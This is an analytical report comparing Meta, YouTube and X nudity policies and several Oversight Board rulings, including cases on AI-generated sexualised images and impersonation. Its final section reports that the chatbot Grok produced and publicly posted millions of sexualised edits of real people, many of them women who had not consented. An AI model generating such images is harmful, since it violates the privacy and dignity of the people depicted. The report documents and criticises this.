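Meta made its largest recent changes to its nudity rules on 14 May 2025. According to the Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), Meta replaced "uncovered female nipples" with "visible female nipples" and added restrictions for users under 18. The new wording can apply to pictures that the old wording did not, such as those showing a nipple through sheer fabric. The rules still allow adults to see "certain instances" of nudity under see-through clothing, but don't specify which.

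The age limits matter more for art and education. According to the versions in Meta's change log, the earlier rules had no label or age limit for ordinary nude paintings or for nudity in the context of genocide or war crimes. Both are now for adults only. If a history museum posts a photograph of naked adult prisoners in a concentration camp, most school pupils can no longer see it there. Meta also raised the minimum age for near nudity, such as a body covered only by an object, from 16 to 18.

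Meta has also narrowed its allowance for satire. It previously let adults see digital images of sexual activity posted "in a satirical or humorous context". The revised policy drops that line but keeps a separate satire provision, which Meta says it needs additional information or context to apply. The post must mock or criticise the banned element itself, or attribute it to someone or something in order to mock them. Even then, Meta allows it only "in certain cases", for adults and with a label. A drawing of nudists that is merely funny could not qualify. A cartoon of a naked emperor that mocks a vain government could qualify, but a reviewer who doesn't know which government the artist meant can't tell whether it does.

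Meta's specialists can still allow a picture that none of these exceptions covers if it is escalated to them, as they sometimes do with photographs of bare-chested Indigenous women.

### YouTube's test of purpose

YouTube first considers a video's purpose. Its *Nudity & Sexual Content Policy*, as of April 2026, bans explicit content "meant to be sexually gratifying", whether the people in it are clothed or not and whether the images are filmed, drawn or animated.

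A reviewer can't see a video's purpose directly, so YouTube lists signs of it. It weighs these factors when deciding whether to remove a video or restrict it to adults: whether breasts, buttocks or genitals are the focal point, whether the pose is meant to arouse, whether the language is lewd, and whether sexual imagery is brief or prolonged. YouTube says the list is incomplete.

YouTube may allow content that would otherwise break its rules if the primary purpose is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic and the content isn't gratuitous. In YouTube's example, a documentary on breast cancer can show bare breasts, but clips taken from it for sexual gratification aren't allowed, even though the footage is the same. A user can also break the policy by collecting nude scenes in a playlist for sexual gratification.

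Under YouTube's guidance on these exceptions, reviewers first check whether a video breaks a rule and, if it does, look for enough context to justify an exception. Basic facts about who is in the video and why are especially useful when it contains nudity. Context can go in the video's footage, narration, title or description, but YouTube may disregard it in comments, tags or the channel's description, because viewers don't always see those. Brief nudity in a play with a longer storyline is more likely to qualify than nude clips from several documentaries with vulgar captions. Hardcore pornography may get no exception, whatever context the uploader adds.

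YouTube's exception has widened since 2010, when it covered some educational, documentary and scientific videos, and only if that was the video's "sole purpose" (Los Angeles Times, *Nudity ban on YouTube?*, 2010). Art now qualifies on the same terms as the other categories, and the qualifying purpose need only be the main one. In December 2025, YouTube also added public-interest content to the exception (Naidu, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*, 2025).

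YouTube says it applies its policies consistently whoever the speaker is. *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* lists the title, the description and the context in the audio or imagery as things YouTube considers. This approach should put unknown artists on a more equal footing with famous ones, but it favours people who know what to write. YouTube says a film with a sex scene may stay up if the uploader names the film, its director and its actors. A careless film student could have a serious work removed because it lacked a description, while someone posting the scene for titillation could copy the credits from a database. YouTube guards against the second case by banning clips that isolate sexual content from a film, but enforcing that ban requires the reviewer to work out why the uploader chose the clip.

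### X's policy of consent and labels

X, formerly Twitter, permits pornography. Its June 2024 policy allowed users to share "consensually produced and distributed adult nudity or sexual behaviour" if they labelled it and did not display it prominently (Euronews, *Musk's X updates policy to officially allow users to post consensual adult*, 2024). The policy put existing practice into writing, and the company said that "what we enforce against hasn't changed" (Rappler, 2024). The policy covered AI-generated images and cartoons as well as photographs.

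Deseret News (2024) reported that X defended the policy partly on artistic grounds, saying that sexual expression "can be a legitimate form of artistic expression". But because the policy permits both art and pornography, X rarely has to separate them to decide whether a post stays up. The distinction mainly affects whether a post needs an adult-content label. X defined adult content as material that is "pornographic or intended to cause sexual arousal", and BetaNews' *Ex-Twitter X goes XXX with relaxation of adult content rules* (2024) mentions "a handful of exceptions". Under that definition, a clinic's picture for a self-examination leaflet needs no label. Adult content may not appear in profile photos or banners, where people would see it without choosing to.

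On X, the person who posts media first decides whether to mark it as sensitive, according to the mid-2026 version of *Your media settings*. If someone repeatedly mislabels posts, X may mark everything that account posts from then on. X may also use automated tools to find and label sensitive media. A mistake about a nude painting on X usually means that fewer people see it, whereas on Facebook it can lead to the post being removed.

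### What each design requires of the person deciding

A clinic, a newspaper reporting on cancer screening, a life-drawing teacher and a pornographic site might all post the same photograph of a bare breast. A Meta reviewer has to recognise that it is a photograph and shows a nipple, then check whether the post fits a listed context. The reviewer should label the clinic's and newspaper's posts and remove the pornographic site's post, along with the teacher's, because Meta's list doesn't include the teacher's purpose. Applying these rules requires little understanding of what art or education is for.

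Reviewers and automated systems still make mistakes when they apply fixed lists. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, more than 90 per cent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram were correct. Those figures cover all policies, so they don't show how well Meta applies its exceptions for nudity. Meta also judges correctness by its own rules, so removing the teacher's photograph would count as correct.

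A YouTube reviewer could keep the teacher's lesson up because teaching is an accepted purpose. The teacher has to supply evidence that the lesson is real, and the reviewer has to watch enough of the video to judge whether it is.

X leaves most of the sorting to the person posting, but its policy depends on consent, which neither a reviewer nor a classifier can determine from a picture. Meta told the Oversight Board that it avoids this problem in its nudity policy by removing banned images whether or not the person shown consented. Facebook will therefore remove a nude photograph that a woman posts of herself for no stated reason, even though she consented. X lets her keep it up with a label, but if a stranger posts the same photograph with the same label, X may not learn that she objects until she finds it and complains.

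## How has the Oversight Board reasoned about nudity that is not sexual?

Between 2021 and 2025, the Oversight Board ruled on three disputes over non-sexual pictures of bare chests. The disputes concerned a breast cancer campaign, a couple raising money for surgery, and four posts showing Indigenous women. The Board overturned Meta's decisions on six of the seven posts, five times because Meta had removed a picture and once because it had left one up.

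### The three-part test

The Board takes its test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that protects freedom of expression. A state that restricts expression must meet three conditions:

1. **Legality.** The rule must be clear and public, so that people know what they may say and officials know what to enforce.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must serve an aim on the treaty's list, which covers the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals.
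3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must actually protect the interest in question, intrude less than any other measure that would work, and be proportionate to that interest.

Suppose Meta removes the photograph the clinic uses in its self-examination leaflet. The Board would first check whether the clinic could have learned from the published rules that Meta would remove the photograph. It would then look for the removal's aim, such as protecting the woman's privacy. If she had agreed to appear in the leaflet, the removal would fail at the third step, because it would protect nobody's privacy.

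The treaty binds states, not companies, so the Board applies it to Meta through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework that Meta committed to in March 2021. This works less well for nudity than for political speech because, as the Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) acknowledges, international human rights bodies have not addressed whether permitting or prohibiting consensual adult nudity affects human rights. The Board therefore takes its questions from the treaty but has had to work out most of the answers itself.

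At the second step, the Board readily accepts Meta's aim of keeping out non-consensual and underage imagery. It is wary of Meta's other aim, sparing viewers who are sensitive to nudity, because this resembles the protection of public morals, which governments have misused against minorities. Meta told the Board that its policy "is not ultimately based on this aim", since moral standards on nudity differ so widely between cultures.

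The Board therefore judges the nudity rules mainly by how well they protect the people in the pictures. This makes consent central to its reasoning, even though Meta designed the rules so that reviewers would not have to determine whether people had consented.

### A post that the rules already allowed

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture to Instagram for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. The picture combined eight photographs of symptoms, with labels such as "ripples" and "wounds", and five of the photographs showed nipples. A classifier removed the post, although Facebook's rules specifically allowed nipples for breast cancer awareness. Facebook restored the post in early December, after the Board had selected the case.

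Facebook then argued that the Board should drop the case because the company and the user no longer disagreed. The Board refused, reasoning in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* that Facebook could otherwise avoid review by correcting errors the Board brought to its attention.

The removal failed the legality step because Facebook had two differing sets of rules and did not tell users which took precedence. The Community Standards contained the exception for breast cancer awareness, but Instagram's own guidelines, the only ones Facebook quoted to the user, mentioned only breastfeeding and mastectomy scars.

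The rule passed the second step because preventing non-consensual and underage imagery is a legitimate aim. But the Board pointed out that Facebook prohibits both kinds of imagery under separate policies, and told the company to enforce those policies instead of over-enforcing its adult nudity policy.

At the third step, the Board found that removing public-interest information without cause cannot be proportionate. Facebook had asked the Board to consider only the outcome, not whether a person or a machine had made the decision. The Board was right to look at the method, because a classifier can repeat the same mistake on every similar picture, whereas a tired reviewer may get one post wrong. Since Facebook restricts images of women's nipples but not men's, the classifier's mistakes mainly affect pictures of women.

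The Board said the error occurred because the system had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the picture in Portuguese. Meta denied this in *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. It said people write "breast cancer" on prohibited pictures to evade its systems, so it cannot train a classifier to allow everything with those words. It also said that breast cancer posts are very rare compared with posts that break the nudity rule, which gives the classifier few examples to learn from.

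Meta's explanation is plausible, but it weakens the company's assurance that it typically automates removals only when the system is at least as accurate as its reviewers. A classifier can match reviewers' accuracy across all nudity and still do badly on breast cancer posts, because those posts are too few to affect the average.

The Board recommended that Meta improve its detection of text on images, have humans review appeals against automated nudity removals, regularly audit a representative sample of those removals, publish figures on how many it reverses, and tell users when a removal was automated. Meta added breast cancer awareness to Instagram's guidelines. According to the Board's recommendation tracker, Meta declined the recommendation on human review and published nothing to show that it carries out the audits.

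Meta improved the classifier in July 2021, according to its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. In one 30-day period in early 2023, the change contributed to Meta sending 2,500 posts to human reviewers that it would previously have removed automatically. This is a real gain from a single case, but the figure counts posts sent for review, not posts that stayed up. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem Meta solved without knowing how many breast cancer posts it still removed by mistake.

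### Why the Board called the "female nipples" rule unworkable

In the breast cancer decision, the Oversight Board did not challenge the rule, because an exception already covered the post. Two years later, it criticised the rule directly in a case that began with an accusation of selling sex.

In 2021, a couple in the United States, both transgender and non-binary, posted a photograph on their shared Instagram account in which they were bare-chested, with flesh-coloured tape over their nipples. In a second photograph, from 2022, one of them was dressed and the other covered their nipples with their hands. The captions said that one of them would soon have top surgery, an operation to create a flatter chest, and announced a fundraiser to pay for it.

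Meta removed both posts for sexual solicitation. Its published policy required an offer or request for sex, together with something sexually suggestive. Its internal instructions were much broader, counting links to social media profiles and subscription sites as an offer, and bare breasts covered by hands or objects as a suggestive pose. Meta admitted that a reviewer could apply these instructions to a model who had merely tagged her photographer. The instructions also conflicted with Meta's nudity policy, which allowed topless photographs if the nipples were covered.

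Meta's reviewers found the first post acceptable after three user reports, but another reviewer removed it after a fourth. Reviewers cleared the second post twice and removed it on the third review. The Board noted that repeated reports make a mistaken removal more likely. If each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly removing a permitted post, and they judge independently, a post reviewed four times has about a 34 per cent chance of being removed. People who dislike an account can exploit this by reporting its posts repeatedly.

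Meta restored the posts once the Board had taken the case, and called the removals "enforcement errors". It added that the pictures would have been allowed even with the nipples showing, because the captions made the non-binary context explicit. That answer shows how much a reviewer had to establish about a person in order to apply the rule on "female nipples":

- The reviewer first had to judge whether the nipples were female. If there was no clear context and the person looked female, Meta's instructions were to treat the nudity as female.
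- The reviewer then had to consider gender identity, because Meta allowed nipples in an explicitly non-binary, gender-neutral or female-to-male transgender context, whatever the size or shape of the breast.
- Surgery came next. A transgender woman who had had a breast augmentation could not show her nipples unless there was scarring over them. After a mastectomy, "scarring" included the area where the breast tissue had been, even if no scar was visible.

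The Board counted at least 18 internal guidance factors on nipples and these exceptions, in addition to the public text. Meta would remove a photograph if a woman posted it but allow the same photograph from someone who identified as non-binary. Dave Willner had wanted rules based on what reviewers could see, but this rule also depended on a person's sex and gender identity, which reviewers often cannot see.

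The rule therefore failed the legality step, and the Board called it unworkable. The Board also found the rule disproportionate, because Meta could often use a warning screen or an age limit instead of removing a picture. It cited Meta's figures for April to June 2022, when Meta restored the post in 21 per cent of the nudity removals that Instagram users appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they think they are right, so the error rate for all nudity removals was probably lower.

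The Board also took Meta's growing list of exceptions as evidence that its underlying assumption was wrong. Meta assumes that a picture of a woman's breasts is sexual, yet it kept adding circumstances in which it is not, from childbirth to protest. Meta could reply that any rule with exceptions is open to this criticism, and that most pictures of bare breasts people would post without the rule might still be sexual, though the Board had no figures on this.

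The Board recommended that Meta adopt "clear, objective, rights-respecting criteria" that do not discriminate by sex or gender, after assessing the effects on human rights. Its members disagreed about whether the nudity policy should distinguish by sex. Some wanted no distinction. Others agreed in principle but doubted that Meta could control non-consensual intimate imagery without one. A third group thought that human rights law permits distinctions by sex if they are reasonable and objective, and that a neutral policy could do more harm. Because of this disagreement, the Board never specified what the new criteria should be, so Meta could have treated everyone equally by banning men's nipples too.

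Meta complied with the ruling on the two posts but has not adopted such criteria. As of November 2026, Meta still prohibits "visible female nipples" and has no equivalent rule for men.

### Four pictures of Indigenous women

In the first two disputes, Meta's own rules permitted the pictures. The June 2025 decision was harder because all four posts, which showed bare-chested Indigenous women in non-sexual settings, broke the written rule and fit no published exception.

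| Picture | Who posted it | What Meta did | What the Board ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Himba women in Namibia | A visitor | Removed it | Restore it |
| A Himba man dancing, with women behind him | An Instagram user | Removed it | Restore it |
| Yanomami women in Brazil | A political party | Removed it, then restored it | Leave it up |
| A Karo woman from Ethiopia, with an article about a Maya village in Mexico | A German newspaper | Left it up | Remove it |

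Experts told the Oversight Board that the Himba and the Yanomami do not regard such nudity as inherently sexual. For the Himba, it is part of their cultural identity, and body paint and adornment signify a connection to their ancestors. The Maya have no tradition of nudity with cultural or spiritual meaning, which mattered in the fourth case.

Since no exception applied, the posts could stay up only if Meta's specialists granted an allowance. They had two kinds available.

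One exception that applied to the Yanomami post was Meta's newsworthiness allowance, which Meta describes publicly and which also kept the Brazilian deputy's film clip up. An allowance can be "narrow", covering a single post, or "scaled", covering something like a phrase wherever it appears. Meta gave the Yanomami post a narrow one. In the post, the party had praised government action against illegal mining on Yanomami land, and Meta judged the nudity incidental to a current political issue.

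Specialists can use the general "spirit of the policy" allowance when following the letter of a rule would defeat its purpose or conflict with Meta's values. Meta keeps its guidelines for using the allowance confidential. Under these guidelines, specialists reviewing Indigenous nudity must consider whether it reflects the group's customs and is socially acceptable there. Regional staff advise on this, and internal teams also check for risks to the people shown. Meta granted this allowance to the German newspaper.

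Meta told the Board that neither allowance applied to the Himba posts. It saw no sign that the women had agreed to the pictures being shared, and thought private individuals had posted them mainly for personal purposes. But the users told the Board that they wanted to promote awareness of Himba culture, and one argued that rules against explicit material should not apply to cultural traditions.

### How the Board inferred consent

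Meta and the Board both treated consent as decisive, but they looked at different evidence for it. Meta relied heavily on who had posted the picture. It assumed that a news outlet's photograph had probably been taken with the woman's agreement and on the understanding that it would be distributed, but it did not assume this about a tourist's photograph.

The Oversight Board relied more on the pictures. The two Himba women stood close to the camera and looked straight into it, and the same post included photographs of them with the visitor. Someone had filmed the dancers at close range during what appeared to be a public performance. The Yanomami women faced the camera and seemed aware of it. The Board also considered custom, noting that the Himba accept this kind of nudity and have seemed open to visitors sharing their way of life.

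In these cases, the Board's method is better than Meta's. The fourth case suggests that a newspaper can buy a picture from an agency without knowing anything about the woman in it, whereas the visitor had clearly met the women he or she photographed. But the signs the Board used show only that the women knew about the camera. Someone who poses for a tourist may not expect strangers around the world to see the photograph, and the Board conceded that agreeing to be photographed does not always mean agreeing to the photograph's distribution.

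The Board then went beyond the evidence in the pictures, saying that once Meta has established that a picture reflects a people's customs, it should treat this as implied consent, particularly if members of the community shared it themselves. That inference is sound for a Himba woman who posts her own photograph, but much weaker for a stranger's photograph of her, because her community's acceptance of bare chests doesn't show that she wants to appear on Instagram. None of the four posts is known to have come from the people shown, so the Board's reasoning is weakest for the kind of post it was reviewing.

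### The Karo woman in an article about the Maya

The German newspaper's post described an American journalist's visit to a Maya village and compared Western and Indigenous ideas about raising children. Its photo showed a bare-chested woman holding a child. The photo seems to have come from a photo agency, and it appears in online collections showing the Karo people of Ethiopia. Meta confirmed to the Board that the woman did not appear to be Maya and that nudity is not part of Maya culture.

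A majority of the Board ordered Meta to remove the post. They reasoned that the allowance protects nudity that reflects a custom, and that the article was about a people who have no such custom. They thought the newspaper had probably known that the woman was not Maya and had chosen an unrelated nude picture anyway. They were also concerned about publishers using misleading images as clickbait. The majority held that presenting the woman as part of another culture harmed her privacy and dignity, whether or not she had agreed to the photograph.

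The minority called the mismatch a minor mistake by a third party. They thought the newspaper had relied on the agency in good faith and that the Board should not restrict speech by assuming bad motives without evidence. They presumed that the woman had consented because nudity is part of Karo culture. They also argued that the picture could not invade a Maya person's privacy because it didn't show one. They would have kept the post up as newsworthy.

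The majority were right that the picture misled readers, but a nudity rule is an odd way to correct that. If the newspaper had used a photograph of a fully dressed Karo woman, it would have misrepresented her culture just as badly, and Meta would have had no reason under this policy to remove it. The third step of the Board's test also requires the least intrusive measure that would work. The newspaper could have corrected the caption or replaced the photograph, and the majority did not explain why removal was necessary.

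The minority's presumption has a problem too. They inferred one woman's consent partly from the fact that other Karo people had often allowed photographs.

### Who could reach the specialists

Only the political party's and the newspaper's posts stayed up after Meta's review. Both accounts were in cross-check, which gives listed users extra review. Perversely, this meant Meta removed two posts that correctly identified the Himba but kept one that used an Ethiopian woman to illustrate an article about Mexico.

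The posts took different routes:

- A classifier removed the picture of the two Himba women. The visitor appealed, and a reviewer confirmed the removal.
- A classifier flagged the dancing video, but nobody looked at it until more people had watched or interacted with it and the classifier flagged it again. A reviewer then removed it, and another rejected the appeal.
- Two reviewers agreed that the newspaper's post broke the rule. Because the account was in cross-check, the post went on to further review, and Meta granted the allowance.
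- The party's post also received extra review, after a classifier had flagged it for graphic violence, but that reviewer removed it for nudity. The party got it back by approaching a personal contact at Meta.

The Oversight Board found that Meta doesn't instruct or empower front-line reviewers to escalate posts that might deserve an allowance. The reviewers who rejected the Himba appeals may therefore have followed their instructions correctly. A user without extra review or a contact inside the company has little chance of reaching anyone who can decide differently.

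Four posts are too few to prove a pattern, especially since Meta chose two of them itself, by referring cases where it had left the content up. The explanation for the pattern is better supported, because Meta acknowledged to the Board that granting allowances only on escalation can lead to unequal enforcement. Meta's progress report for the second half of 2025 also states that it had not yet published its criteria for joining cross-check, and until it does, users can't find out what would qualify them for the extra review.

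### A public exception that only specialists apply

In its one formal recommendation, the Board said Meta should publish its exception for bare-chested Indigenous women, covering nudity that reflects "socially accepted custom and belief" and does not misrepresent it. The Board said only specialists should apply the exception, after escalation.

The Board preferred a published exception to private discretion for three reasons. At the legality step, it reasoned that users cannot follow confidential guidelines or use them in an appeal. It also thought that a company that keeps granting the same allowance should consider writing it into the policy, and Meta had said that its specialists repeatedly receive cases of cultural nudity. Finally, with a public exception, Indigenous women would no longer have to be "newsworthy" or educational to appear bare-chested online. Under the existing rule, Meta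 would remove an ordinary picture of a bare-chested woman's daily life, even if she had posted it herself.

In 2023, the Board described such a rule's effect on women who traditionally go bare-chested as "severe". It also criticised Meta for a confusing patchwork of exceptions, which sits awkwardly with its 2025 proposal to add another. In 2025, it found the ban on "visible female nipples" sufficiently clear "as applied to the facts of these cases". That finding is compatible with the earlier criticism, since nobody doubted that the people pictured in the 2025 cases were women, but the Board had moved from questioning the rule to proposing exceptions to it.

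The Board let only specialists apply the exception because the decision depends on context. A reviewer with a few seconds can recognise a nipple, but is unlikely to know whether a particular people accepts this form of nudity or whether the caption identifies that people correctly. Meta had stressed that any new exception would be hard to enforce with its current technology. The Board replied that the company already distinguishes some kinds of nudity by context, such as nudity in acts of protest, and that Indigenous expression deserves the same effort.

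The Board knew that letting only specialists apply the exception could preserve the inequality it had just criticised. It therefore suggested that front-line reviewers look for objective signs that a post may qualify, such as hashtags, location tags, body paint, jewellery, feathers or ceremonial objects, and pass those posts to specialists. Front-line reviewers could do this without deciding whether the nudity was customary. The Board also proposed an appeal route through which Indigenous communities could ask Meta to restore pictures or remove those that misrepresent them. It thought Meta should consider the same approach for other traditions, such as the Reed Dance in Eswatini.

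This division of labour is the most useful idea in the decision. Front-line reviewers follow a rule, using signs that anyone can check to decide which posts go to specialists, who then apply a broader standard. This would still miss some posts, since a Himba woman's photo of herself at home, without a hashtag or ceremonial dress, might show none of the signs. People posting pornography could also add the hashtags.

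The bigger weakness is that the Board left this idea out of its formal recommendation. It wrote only that Meta "could" create such a pathway, and Meta has to respond publicly only to recommendations. If Meta published the exception and did nothing else, the visitor to Namibia would know that the photograph might qualify but would find it no easier to reach someone who could approve it.

### What Meta did next

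Meta agreed to restore the two Himba posts and remove the newspaper's. In *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), updated that August, Meta promised to "explore updates" to its nudity policy that would give more detail about the allowance. It did not promise to publish the exception, and it marked the recommendation "Assessing Feasibility". Meta explained that each case involves a lot of nuance and that sensitivities vary between cultures. Its progress report for the second half of 2025 gives the same status and describes the work as in progress.

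Meta has also been slow to explain the "spirit of the policy" allowance in general. The Board had recommended an explanation in an earlier case, about a request for donated medicines in Sri Lanka. The Board accepted that a company moderating on this scale needs some catch-all to prevent clear injustices, but wanted Meta to publish its criteria and use the allowance only in exceptional cases. Meta agreed to add an explanation for users, but at the end of 2025 it was "still considering ways" to do so.

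In late November 2026, almost eighteen months after the decision, Meta's published nudity policy contained no exception for Indigenous or other cultural nudity. It mentioned culture only in the opening rationale, as a reason why some viewers may be sensitive to nudity. As written, the policy prohibited a Himba woman from posting a picture of herself in traditional dress.

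## What changes when the image shows a real person who did not agree?

Whether a real person agreed to appear in a picture is a separate question from how much the picture shows and what it is for. Suppose the clinic asks an image model to give the woman in its self-examination leaflet a well-known newsreader's face. The picture would show no more of the body than before, and its purpose would still be medical. But the newsreader never agreed to appear bare-breasted in a leaflet, and a health exception doesn't make up for the missing consent.

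A picture can also do serious harm without containing nudity, and nudity rules don't cover such pictures. Experts told the Oversight Board that in some conservative communities, a fabricated picture of a woman in public with men can lead to forced marriage or violence.

The Board inferred the Indigenous women's consent partly from how they faced the camera, but a model can make anyone face the camera.

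### Two public figures and the word "photoshop"

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) concerned two AI-generated nudes. One resembled an Indian public figure, seen from behind with her face visible, and came from an Instagram account devoted to AI pictures of Indian women. The other resembled an American public figure being groped, and a user posted it to a Facebook group for AI creations. The Board decided that neither image belonged on Meta's platforms.

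Meta's nudity policy handled both pictures poorly. The Indian picture didn't break the policy, because the ban on bare buttocks covered only close-ups. The American picture did, because Meta counted the groping as squeezing a breast. Neither result depended on whether the woman had agreed.

Meta relied mainly on another rule, the ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings" in its bullying and harassment policy. It told the Board that "derogatory" referred to manipulated images sexualised in ways the target would probably not want and would therefore find derogatory. The Board thought "non-consensual" would be a clearer term. It also found "photoshop" dated, because the word suggests manual editing and people now make many of these images with generative models.

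The Board also objected to where the rule was listed, because putting it under bullying implies that people post such pictures to harass someone. But the user who posted the American picture claimed to be entertaining people, and others want an audience or money. The RATI Foundation, an Indian organisation that helps victims get these pictures removed, told the Board that it had never heard of the rule and had been reporting the pictures under other policies. If an organisation that does this work didn't know about the rule, ordinary users had little chance of finding it.

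The Board wanted Meta to move the photoshop rule into its adult sexual exploitation policy, which bans non-consensual intimate imagery. Meta replied that the two were very different, because the policy requires a sign that the person did not consent and the photoshop rule does not. The Board called this an enforcement choice and proposed that Meta treat evidence of AI generation or manipulation as a sign of non-consent.

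The Board also considered a much broader change, under which Meta would presume that intimate imagery was non-consensual unless something indicated otherwise. Meta could then remove a nearly nude photograph that a couple had posted of themselves because nothing showed that both had agreed. The Board rejected this change because it would remove too many permitted posts and Meta's automated tools could not apply it. The Board accepted that its narrower proposal would still remove some AI pictures that people had willingly made of themselves. Meta acknowledged a mistake of this general kind in the Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024), where it had wrongly removed a picture of candidates.

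The Board reasoned that labelling the pictures as AI-generated would not have helped, because the harm comes from people seeing and sharing them, not only from people believing they are real. The Indian post already had hashtags indicating that the picture was made with AI.

The two women also received very different protection. Meta had added the American picture to a bank of known images, which its systems use to find and remove copies automatically. It did so after the press reported that such pictures were spreading. There was no such press coverage of the Indian picture. A user reported it, but Meta's system closed the report because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours, then closed the appeal as well. Meta added the picture to the bank only after the Board asked why it hadn't. A woman who isn't famous can expect even less press coverage, so a system that relies on it will mostly miss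 pictures of her.

### The woman in the eight-second video

The Board's June 2026 decision on the video of a woman in a tight dress concerned a real person who had not agreed to be shown. An Instagram user posted the eight-second clip in September 2025, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's automated system flagged it the next day and two users reported it as pornography, but nobody reviewed it. One of the two users appealed to Meta, which again did not review it, and then to the Board. According to this user, the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend. The friend had already closed her account, but the person who posted the video kept making sexualised content with her image.

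Meta's specialists looked at the video once the Board raised it, and left it up for adults only. Under Meta's policy, a post counts as non-consensual intimate imagery only if it meets three conditions:

1. The imagery is non-commercial and was produced in a private setting.
2. The person is nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity, or in a sexually suggestive pose. AI-generated imagery counts.
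3. Something indicates that the person did not consent to the sharing. This can be a vengeful caption or other context, an independent source such as the police or the press, or a report from the person shown or someone with the same name.

The first condition has become stricter. The version the Board quoted in 2024 read "non-commercial or produced in a private setting", and the Board had wanted Meta to drop this condition for AI-made images. The setting is an odd test for a fabricated video because nobody filmed it.

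The second condition depends on what "near nudity" means, and Meta defines it differently in different policies. The shared definition covers people whose nipples, genitals or buttocks are partly revealed behind an object, a digital overlay or see-through clothing. For non-consensual intimate imagery, Meta adds lingerie and similar clothing worn in private, because abusers often share pictures of that kind. It keeps the narrower definition in its nudity policy to avoid removing harmless posts. Each choice is reasonable, but together they produced this result for the video:

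| Policy | Did Meta consider her nearly nude? | Does it need a sign of non-consent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | No | No | Adults only |
| Bullying and harassment (the photoshop rule) | No | No | No violation |
| Adult sexual exploitation | Yes | Yes | No violation unless she reports it |

Only one policy was broad enough to cover the clothing of the woman in the video, and it required evidence that she hadn't consented. Two others didn't require that evidence but didn't apply to what she was wearing. Her poses didn't count as sexually suggestive because Meta reserves that term for things like bending over in underwear. Meta told the Board that it would have removed the video if she had reported it herself, but that without her report it had no indication that she was "a real person".

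The Board was rightly troubled that the woman's silence was treated as a reason to doubt that she existed. She had closed her account, presumably because of these videos. The Board found that the video met all three conditions and ordered Meta to remove it. An age limit was not enough, since adults could go on sharing the video.

On the third condition, the Board held that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default. It reasoned that such videos take away people's control over their own image and that the harm is severe and falls mostly on women, so Meta should put safety first.

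This holding is narrower than it sounds because the Board already defines sexualised impersonation as the sexual use of someone's likeness without their consent. The difficult question for a reviewer is whether the video imitates a real person. The Board suggested looking for clues in captions, comments, page titles and reports. If there are none, and the user has disclosed that the content is AI-made, the reviewer may conclude that the woman is invented. A careful abuser could exploit this by disclosing the use of AI and leaving out a real woman's name, so that only someone who knew her could tell Meta who she was.

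### Who may report for someone else

Meta doesn't generally accept a friend's report as evidence of non-consent, because it can't reliably verify that the friend speaks for the person shown. It worries that people would make false claims about pictures that consenting adults had shared. For instance, an angry former partner could try to get lingerie photographs a woman had shared of herself removed by claiming to act for her.

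The Board proposed letting users designate "connected accounts", such as those of friends or relatives, that could report on their behalf. This largely addresses Meta's concern about false reports, since only someone the woman had chosen could report for her. But few people are likely to designate anyone before they are attacked, and the woman in this case no longer had an account. Some Board members would also have let users report on behalf of people they recognised who had no account. That would have covered her, but it would again let strangers make false claims. The Board also considered matching users' faces against uploaded pictures, but rejected this because of the risks to privacy and the risks of surveillance and bias.

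Meta removed the video. In its reply to the Oversight Board, updated on 22 September 2026, it marked all three of the Board's new recommendations "assessing feasibility". The third was to add a separate category for AI-made sexualised impersonation to Meta's reporting forms.

Meta objected most to treating impersonation as a sign of non-consent, which it did not consider "operationally feasible". Its example was a person who approvingly shares a nearly nude AI image of themselves. This is a good objection to the Board's 2024 proposal, which would have treated evidence of AI generation as enough to signal non-consent, but a weak one to the 2026 version, which is limited to impersonation. Someone who shares an image of themselves isn't impersonating anyone.

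On connected accounts, Meta repeated that it would need to verify who was authorised to report. But it already accepts reports from someone who has the same name as the person in the picture, which seems a weaker check than being designated in advance. Meta also pointed to StopNCII.org, where adults can create digital fingerprints of intimate images so that participating platforms can find copies. This helps a woman who knows about a particular picture, but an abuser with an image model can easily make another.

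### Grok and the bikini requests

A few weeks before the Board took up the Instagram video, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began making sexualised pictures of real people. According to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), a new editing feature let users alter pictures of real people with prompts such as "put her in a bikini". Users could send these requests to Grok's account on X, which xAI also owns, and the account posted the results publicly.

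Interest surged on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. They analysed 525,000 of the images with two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women.

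The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, gave a higher estimate of about three million. It classified a random sample of 20,000 images, found 65 per cent sexualised, and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Sampling error would change the estimate by only about 30,000 images either way. The two figures probably differ mostly because the groups counted different things. The Center included men as well as children, for whom no consent rule could permit such images, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the Grok images it analysed.

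None of these studies measured consent. Some of the pictures may have shown invented people, or users who had asked for pictures of themselves, so three million is not a count of victims. Still, many women clearly had not agreed. One told Grok to delete a picture of her and wrote, "I didn't give you my permission".

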